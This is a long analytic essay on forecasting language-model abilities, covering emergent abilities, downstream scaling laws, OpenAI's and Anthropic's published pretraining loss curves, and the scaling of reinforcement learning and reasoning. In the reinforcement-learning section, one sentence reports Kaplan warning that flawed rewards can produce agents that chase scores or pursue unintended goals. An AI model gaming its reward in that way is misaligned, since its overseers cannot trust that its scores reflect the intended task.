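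Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this when they found, on six BIG-Bench tasks, that the loss on the right answer was already improving in models whose scores were flat. They thought this didn't fully explain the jumps, partly because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require a chain of correct steps. The Brier score results weaken that objection, since multiple-choice scoring also applies a threshold. But Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that such abilities never occur.

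### Why the jumps still matter

People often need exact answers. Replying to the critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gave the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. Giving partial credit for 37 instead of 38 would do little to show whether the chatbot can add. Wei granted that a smooth substitute score would be very valuable if forecasters could use it to predict the exact score, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could. The computer scientist Tianshi Li argued similarly in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the scoring explanation does not let anyone predict when a jump will come, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

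Partial credit can also be a poor guide to the exact score. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examines a word-unscrambling task on which the number of tokens needing correction fell at first and then levelled off. This number correlated only weakly with the share of words that models got exactly right.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to wrong options. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right option from 0.2 to 0.3, but raises that of a tempting wrong one from 0.15 to 0.35. The larger model is better at predicting the right answer, but it now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong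 options.

Some jumps in performance still appear when a different metric is used. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese set of exam questions, the Brier score and the probability of the right option showed the same tipping point as accuracy once pretraining loss fell below a certain level. Wei points to a task of transliterating phonetic symbols, in which the loss itself has a kink.

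Luck may be part of the explanation. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that were trained on addition from different random starting points and then tested on longer numbers. Their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. A laboratory that trains its largest model once gets only one result from such a distribution, and it could not use a smooth curve through the averages to predict which cluster that result would fall into.

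The scoring explanation therefore accounts for the shape of many jumps, probably most of those on BIG-Bench, but doesn't give forecasters a way to predict them. *From Approximation to Emergence* sensibly suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes to the score, the prompt and the subset of questions, and if somebody can identify a mechanism.

### Long tasks in practice

The arithmetic of the 50-step task suggests a way to forecast all-or-nothing success, which is to measure the accuracy of single steps and multiply. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s, if each step succeeds with probability p:

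H = ln s / ln p

At high accuracy, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth of its value makes H about ten times as long. Small and shrinking gains on short questions can therefore let a model finish much longer tasks, so time horizons can grow exponentially at a steady rate even with diminishing returns on each step.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable and that a model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a simple task that required no outside knowledge or planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, a model would have a better than even chance of still being right after 68 turns. But the accuracy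 of Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without written reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

The models became less accurate over successive turns. By inserting wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, the researchers showed that a model makes more mistakes after seeing its own. Larger models lasted longer but still had this weakness, while models trained to reason before answering did not. In a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 without written reasoning could not complete four steps, while its reasoning counterpart R1 completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. A forecaster in 2024 who estimated success on long tasks by multiplying first-turn accuracy across turns would have been far too optimistic about the models of the day, and could not have foreseen how much written reasoning would help.

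### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known attempt to forecast an ability before a model existed. The company used HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for a short program in the language Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell roughly as a power law in compute:

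average of −log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on coding problems by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded the predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

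This partly answers Wei's challenge, because OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4's programs would work, even though each program either works or doesn't. But the method needs pass rates above zero, so OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in it could solve at least once, given enough attempts. The method therefore could not cover abilities that the small models lacked altogether. The advance predictions also did not extend to the professional exams, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 scored around the top 10% and GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%.

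The report also describes a failure of extrapolation on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model reads the odds and result of a bet and decides whether taking it was a good decision. The right answer depends on the odds, but the worked examples only include good bets that won and bad bets that lost, so a model can wrongly learn to judge by the result. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, a pattern called inverse scaling, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster extending the earlier trend would have got even the direction wrong. Wei considers this one of the clearest cases of emergence and doubts that scoring the task differently would make the change look smooth.

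### How many tasks follow a simple law

OpenAI chose its own examples. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) took 46 tasks that other researchers had used to argue that abilities scale predictably, and tested whether scores on these also followed a simple curve that becomes a straight line when the loss is suitably transformed. Scores did so on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to use.

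The link between loss and ability also depended on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models appeared to answer better than C4 models with the same loss, but this reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

The 39% figure depends partly on the experimental setup. When Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks across two sets of experiments, some of the trends changed shape. Scores on a commonsense test rose and fell in one set but followed a clean scaling law in the other, perhaps because of details such as the number of answer choices. A reading test showed no trend among models with similar losses but a visible one across a wider range of losses. As the paper acknowledges, better experiments might show that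 some of the irregular tasks are regular. An irregular task's curve is no basis for a forecast until someone has done those experiments.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the simple curve with a small neural network, trained on the records of 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network takes a model's scores over the first 20% of a new run, plus the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens, and predicts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. The usual method, which fits an S-shaped curve from average loss to accuracy, had an average error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss.

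Part of the gain came from not averaging, because two models can have the same average loss while one is moderately good at everything and the other is excellent at some text and poor at the rest. On eight of the ten main benchmarks, a version of the predictor given only past scores did better than one also given average probabilities. The S-shaped curves did worst on unfamiliar families of models, with errors around four times as large as on repeats of familiar runs. The new method still only projects runs that are already under way, so it extrapolates about fivefold in training, compared with a thousandfold in OpenAI's forecast.

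### When equal loss means equal ability

These results seem to conflict with the argument in *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) that models with the same loss have the same abilities, provided that they learned from the same data. The argument draws on *LLMs on the Line* (2025), which found that the match held across changes in model size, network design, training settings and even the way the text was cut into tokens. In a small check of their own, Lourie and colleagues trained two network designs on the same text and plotted scores on several easy tests against loss. All the points fell on a common trend.

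The condition about data probably explains most of the apparent conflict. Two models trained on the same text tend to learn the same things in the same order, so average loss is a fair summary of how much each has learned. If one was trained on more code and the other on more fiction, they can have the same average loss but very different abilities. Developers change their data between generations, and the finding covers only pretraining, not the training that follows it.

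Even with the data fixed, a forecaster cannot use the match to determine which abilities come with a loss that no model has reached. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often cannot predict those abilities. The match is most useful for engineering, because a developer choosing between two designs can pick the one that reaches a given loss with less compute, without knowing which abilities will come with that loss.

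### The best score that compute can buy

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, related benchmark scores directly to pretraining compute, without using loss. They collected scores for about 7,000 openly available models, most of which had received further training after pretraining. To estimate how high the best models scored for a given amount of pretraining compute, they fitted an S-shaped boundary for each benchmark that 98% of the models should fall below. They then fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked whether it held for models from the next. The attainable scores below are for 10²⁴ operations, a little less than twice Chinchilla's budget.

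| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score | Did the boundary hold over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 83% | Less well at first |
| BBH | Hard tasks from BIG-Bench | 70% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56% | Yes |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | No, it kept rising |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% | Yes |

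On the four stable benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable mathematics score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from about 3% at the start of their data to about 94% at the end, while on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Compute therefore sets a fairly firm limit on how much a model knows, but a much looser one on how well it reasons, where training methods have improved quickly.

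These boundaries are more regular than what Lourie and colleagues found, partly because they describe only the best models at each level of compute. The test was also easier in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues compared periods only within the range of compute that both periods covered. They showed that the boundary is stable over time, but not that it can be extended to larger compute budgets.

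### Whether any regularity governs new abilities

Some sceptics conclude that no law-like pattern governs new abilities. They argue that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts text, and that although larger models have gained new abilities so far, no known regularity implies that this will continue. Models may learn only the tasks represented in their training data, in which case progress would stop once the data contained no new tasks. This could happen without warning, just as the speeds of airliners and computer processors rose for decades and then levelled off.

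The sceptics are right about what scaling laws describe, and the 28 irregular tasks out of 46 support their view, but "no regularity" is too strong. OpenAI predicted pass rates on coding problems across a thousandfold range of compute. Models that learn from the same data gain similar abilities at the same loss, and on four of six benchmarks the best attainable score for a given compute held steady from one period to the next. In each case, somebody had already built a test for the ability, and some existing models could already pass parts of it. The sceptics' conclusion still holds for abilities that no model has yet shown or that nobody has thought to test.

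But if loss curves can't be used to predict which abilities come next, they can't rule out new ones either. Performance on the Word in Context benchmark seemed to have plateaued until PaLM. Forecasts of catastrophe mostly concern untested abilities, such as carrying out a long cyberattack without help. If such an attack took 50 steps, a model with 90% accuracy per step would almost never complete it, so a test that recorded only completed attacks would show almost nothing. At 99% accuracy per step, the model would succeed more often than not. Evaluators who scored each step separately would have a better chance of anticipating that change.

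## Whether pretraining stalled, and what the laboratories' loss curves show

Loss is useful for forecasting only if developers can keep lowering it. In late 2024, many people in and around the AI industry came to believe that developers no longer could, and said that scaling had hit a wall. Outsiders had to judge this mostly from product launches and leaks, because laboratories kept the losses of their largest models secret. OpenAI published its figures in November 2026 and Anthropic followed in December, so anyone can now check the claim directly.

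### The case for a wall

Gary Marcus, the sceptic who later criticised METR's chart, published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. He argued that scaling laws were only observations that might stop holding, and that better prediction of text did not measure comprehension. The essay looked premature when GPT-4 came out a year later and did much better than GPT-3.5 on most tests, though Marcus had been writing more about truthfulness and reliability than about exam scores.

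The idea spread in November 2024, when similar complaints came from inside the laboratories. The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees did not find it reliably better at writing code. Bloomberg reported similar disappointment at Google over a new Gemini model and at Anthropic over Claude 3.5 Opus. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, from December 2024, describes a similar pattern in public releases. For about a year, laboratories had released surprisingly good smaller models, but no bigger models that were dramatically better than the previous best. Anthropic had promised a small Claude 3.5 Haiku and a large Claude 3.5 Opus, but only Haiku appeared.

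Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to make scaling OpenAI's strategy, told Reuters that November that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. A year later, he said that an age of scaling had run from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an "age of research". He said that making models a hundred times larger would not transform what they could do, though he did not say that larger models would be no better.

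OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people were disappointed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller rival. GPT-5 followed in August. Each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less compute than GPT-4.5.

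By early 2025, the idea that pretraining might be stalling had reached people who study AI law. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China were about to enact or revise laws on advanced AI. These efforts largely assumed that ever-larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable systems, but Caputo saw growing evidence that this approach "may be hitting a wall".

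Old benchmarks added to the impression that models had stopped improving, but they were poor evidence for it because scores were already close to the highest achievable. OpenAI's results on the MMLU exam questions rose only from 86.4% with GPT-4 to 88.7% with GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% with GPT-4.1 a year later. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating.

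### Scarce chips and cheaper gains

Analysts at Epoch AI accepted most of these facts but thought that the pause in scaling was temporary and partly due to a shortage of chips. One of them, Josh You, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them. The number needed was probably higher. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The newer H100 is about three times as fast, so a run a hundred times as large as GPT-4's in the same time would take 25,000 × 100/3, or more than 800,000 chips.

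OpenAI also needed its chips to run experiments and to answer users' questions, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute. You told Transformer that committing about half of the chips to a single run for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible". To release a model a hundred times larger every two years, a company would have to increase its computing capacity tenfold every year. You thought doing so every three years might be feasible, though capacity would still have to grow about fivefold a year.

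Developers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into ability, mainly reinforcement learning and letting models reason at length before answering. Anthropic may also have had an economic reason for not releasing Claude 3.5 Opus. SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the chip industry, reported that Anthropic had trained the model successfully but preferred to use it to produce training data for the cheaper Sonnet. In a note quoted by Willison (2025), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said Anthropic had told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and did not count as a 10²⁶-operation model, and that future models would be much bigger.

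If the analysts were right, loss would start falling again once companies had more chips and a reason to use them for pretraining. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's article *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, charts the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all the losses on the same sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 is at about 0.99 and GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 0.91. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives figures for several later models in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 are both at about 0.904 and o3 is at 0.902, so the curve was almost flat for about two years. GPT-4.5 is the exception, at 0.876.

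The plateau lasted until GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and thezvi dates the renewed decline to GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, only roughly matched the loss of GPT-4.5, which was more than a year older. Loss then fell quickly, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released by November.

GPT-4 has a perplexity of 2.48, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a perplexity of 2.14. The reciprocal of perplexity is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens that came next. This typical probability rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to about 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but by less than one percentage point between GPT-4 and o3.

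Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the chart, one for the years before February 2026 and one for the months since. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the earlier line and by about 0.156 a year on the later one. The 0.022 figure overstates progress in 2024 and 2025, because most of the decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

OpenAI attributes the fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that an ordinary explanation like this should be the default, and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis. On gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described a model codenamed Spud, from about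 March 2026, as two years of research coming together. gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to apply its accumulated research and use computing power it had not yet put into pretraining. If gw is right, the steep decline should ease once OpenAI has caught up.

GPT-4.5 allows a rough check of whether the scaling laws held in the flat years, which a chart of loss against time can't show. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, wrote when the model came out that it had used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. With the constants printed in the Chinchilla paper, ten times the compute should remove about 30% of the reducible loss. At least 0.18 of GPT-4's loss was reducible, because OpenAI later reached a loss of 0.732 on the same code,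 so the predicted drop was at least about 0.05. GPT-4.5's loss was only about 0.03 lower than GPT-4's.

This suggests that GPT-4.5 gained less from its extra compute than the Chinchilla law would predict. But the Chinchilla constants come from web text, and loss on code may fall at a different rate. Even if the gain was smaller than predicted, the larger model did achieve a lower loss.

### Why ability kept rising

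Models kept gaining ability while OpenAI's loss was flat. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki by comparing loss with ability, as measured by Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Jared Kaplan was the first author of OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
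|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models cannot be compared by loss, because each company uses its own data and units. Their scores are roughly comparable, though Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one.

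From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. The nearly identical losses suggest that OpenAI built these models on the same pretrained model, or on very similar ones, and that most of the gain came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. The same explanation fits the three Claude Sonnets, across which the score rose by more than 10 points at the same loss.

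GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. In a passage quoted in Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper bound. GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for GPT-4.5, since neither model reasons at length before answering. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so the larger pretraining run did produce a better model. It disappointed people partly because o1 had already scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss.

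Comparing recent models by loss can also be misleading. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, lower than that of Opus 5.5, but it scored 175.8, 1.6 points below Opus 5.5.

METR's time horizons also rose during the flat years. Understanding AI puts them at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5. This roughly 45-fold increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI progress had stopped, even allowing for METR's tidy tasks.

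Falling loss also does not always bring faster gains in ability right away. The best score on Epoch AI's public index, whose scale differs from Anthropic's, rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 155.1 in December and 162.5 the following June. It gained 7.6 points in a half-year when OpenAI's loss was flat, and 7.4 in the next, when loss had begun to fall. 机器之心 reports that METR also found no acceleration in the index to match the faster improvement in OpenAI's loss. The index has risen faster since June 2026, so the improvement in pretraining may have taken some months to reach released models.

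### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic's loss fell more steadily than OpenAI's. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had a loss of 0.295 about a year later. The three Sonnets released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. Claude Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Opus 5.5 reached 0.243 in September. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, has a loss of 0.237. Three internal models from August, September and November 2026 had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

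机器之心 describes this curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview (0.063 over 37 months), then by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November internal model (0.025 over seven months). The recent decline looks less steep if we count only released models.

Including the internal models probably exaggerates the acceleration. Anthropic spent months testing each released model and preparing its launch before the date shown on the chart, while an internal model can appear as soon as it exists. The August internal model had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released later. Anthropic may well have sped up, but there is much less evidence of this than there is for OpenAI.

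These figures are flat only during the eight months of the Sonnet models, possibly because Anthropic kept using the same pretrained model. The long plateau therefore looks more like a problem at OpenAI than a limit on the whole field.

Public research on pretraining also kept advancing. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training about 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it about 3.7 times as efficient. They used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model and judged the models mostly on easy multiple-choice questions, so the gains may differ at the largest scales.

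### Doubts about the measurements

OpenAI may have made more progress after GPT-4 than its chart suggests. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 divided text into tokens with the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o switched to o200k. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can represent the same text with fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this change.

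If GPT-4o's new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token would be equivalent to 0.91/0.95, or about 0.96, with the new tokenizer. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then be an improvement of nearly 6%, although the two models look almost equal on the chart. But the tokenizer changed with GPT-4o, so the change can't explain why loss stayed flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 or why it fell so fast in 2026.

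OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code is small. Toby Ord, who described the scaling paradox, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely. The choice of text could produce such an artefact. Programming habits and software libraries change, so a newer model may predict recent code better because its training data included more code like it. OpenAI says that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of the data they were trained on.

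Microsoft tested its own model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's sample, split into the same tokens. Its log-perplexity was 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and well below GPT-4.5's. A low loss on this test is therefore not unique to OpenAI's models, which makes some kinds of artefact less likely. But Microsoft's model is also recent, so the result doesn't rule out that newer models do better because their training data included this code or code like it.

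Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte. This measure divides a model's total error by the length of the text in bytes rather than tokens, so a change in how models split text into tokens would not distort it. Laboratories would still need to test their models on the same text, and to include several kinds of text.

Pachocki takes the fall in loss seriously for a different reason, saying that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once loss reached about 0.76. This is evidence that the newer models are better, but weaker evidence that lower loss made them better. As thezvi points out, we should expect a correlation when everything is improving at once.

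### Which version of the claim was right

The people who inferred in late 2024 that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were right. Apart from GPT-4.5, the pretraining loss of the company's models hardly changed from GPT-4 to the end of 2025. If the losses weren't corrected for a change of tokens, that could explain only the beginning of the plateau. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in November 2024 that "there is no wall", which was true of the models' abilities but a poor description of the company's pretraining.

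The claim that further pretraining could improve models only a little was wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.141 lower than o3's, a bigger fall than the 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anthropic's loss also kept falling, on different data. The claim could still be right only if an artefact accounted for a very large share of the fall in OpenAI's loss. The broader claim that AI progress as a whole had stopped was wrong even in the years when OpenAI's loss was flat.

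Sutskever's version is harder to judge. OpenAI credits research as well as compute for its progress in 2026, and Kaplan says that most of that year's Claude models, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Both statements are consistent with the view that new ideas now matter more than larger training runs. Testing that view would require laboratories to publish the compute used to reach each loss and, ideally, the results of training larger models with the same data and methods.

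## Reinforcement learning, thinking time and better algorithms

While the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was flat, the models improved through reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before answering, and methods that get more out of the same compute. Researchers know much less about how these scale than about how pretraining does.

The timing of overall progress is weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning and reasoning models mattered. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found the same acceleration, but it came several months before reasoning models became common. Their test also reported an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

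### Rewarding right answers

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with a known answer. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 such problems. In their standard set-up, each training step had four stages:

1. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 48 problems, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per solution.
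2. A program checked the final answers and gave each solution a reward of +1 or −1.
3. The training program subtracted the average reward for that problem. If 4 of the 16 solutions were right, the average was −0.5, so a right solution scored +1.5 and a wrong one −0.5.
4. It adjusted the parameters to make the tokens of the positive solutions more likely and those of the negative ones less likely.

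If all 16 solutions are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can sometimes solve already. It also gets little information from each attempt. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, but this method only marks a whole solution, thousands of tokens long, as right or wrong.

The checker can also reward the wrong thing. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can produce agents that chase scores or pursue unintended goals.

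### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip) to find out how the share of problems solved grows with compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the average pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

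A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted its results up to 100,000. The curve levels off at a pass rate of 64.5%, so further training with the same model, method and problems should not raise the rate much above that.

With the fitted B of 1.7, a model has made about 2% of its possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid and 98% at ten times C_mid. Another tenfold increase in compute could then add only the remaining 2%, far less than an extrapolation from the steep middle of the curve would predict. Under the Chinchilla law for pretraining, by contrast, each tenfold increase removes about 30% of the reducible loss, however many came before.

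Choosing the wrong formula can make the forecast badly wrong. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the predicted ceiling to 0.74, while the S-curve gave 0.645 with either starting point.

The ceiling applies to one combination of model and method, and developers can raise it. In an early version of the set-up, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer solutions during training slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter one using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who chose on early results would have picked a worse method for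 long runs.

Khatri and colleagues extrapolated only twofold, and they tested the model on held-out problems from the same collection they trained it on. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line plotted against the logarithm of compute. How well each predicted later performance depended on the training problems and the subject tested.

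Developers could scale up reinforcement learning quickly at first because it used a small share of training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. Starting from 3.75%, a developer can increase reinforcement learning compute about 27-fold before it matches pretraining compute. After that, another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by more than five.

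### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities that pretraining has created, as OpenAI describes it, its gains should run out unless pretraining keeps improving.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by comparing how often a model solves a problem in one attempt with how often it does so at least once in 1,024. They trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on 48,000 maths problems. Most often, especially in maths, success on a single attempt rose but success within 1,024 attempts fell. The models had become more reliable on problems they could already solve, but had lost some rare solutions.

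Training had the opposite effect on BoxNet, a planning task that Qwen almost never solved at first. It raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

The researchers also sorted Qwen's solutions by strategy. After training, it used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This doesn't prove that the strategies were new, because a strategy that the original model used in 5% of its answers would be missing from a set of 16 answers 44% of the time.

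The evidence mostly supports OpenAI's description, at least for short training runs on small models. But Khatri and colleagues cite a longer run, of 16,000 GPU-hours, that found strategies beyond the original model's. Making rare strategies more common can also matter as much as adding a new ability, because a user who gets one answer is unlikely to see a strategy the model uses once in a thousand attempts.

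Gains in maths did not reliably carry over to other subjects, which is a bigger problem for forecasts of general ability. When Qwen and Gemma were trained on the same problems, their scores on many other tests moved in opposite directions. Rapid progress on tasks that can be checked automatically is therefore weak evidence of progress on tasks that can't.

### Thinking time

GPT-4 could already make good use of written reasoning, and OpenAI says this led it to develop that ability deliberately, which produced today's reasoning models. When the company announced o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy in a maths competition rose by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute per answer. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute, a gain of about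 5 points per tenfold increase.

Another way to use more compute on a question is to make many attempts at it. In Cheng and colleagues' BoxNet results from October 2026, each tenfold increase in attempts, over the range from one to 1,024, added an average of 10 points before reinforcement learning and nearly 14 after it. Extra attempts help only if somebody can tell which one is right, and the gains must eventually shrink because no score can exceed 100%.

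Toby Ord objects that gains from thinking time are costly and that someone has to pay for them again with every question. A developer pays for a training run only once and can spread the cost over every later answer.

A model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. An answer of 500 tokens takes 7 × 10¹³ operations, and one with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 20 times as many. About 420 million of the longer answers use as much compute as training the model did. A service answering 100 million such questions a day would use that much in just over four days. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of thinking time, each tenfold increase in compute per answer raises accuracy by the same amount.

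The usual reply is that prices fall quickly. When better methods let a smaller model do the same work, each token costs less. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so a model that needs a sixth of the compute has about 41% as many parameters and costs about 41% as much per token to run. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to solve on its first attempt problems that used to take many attempts.

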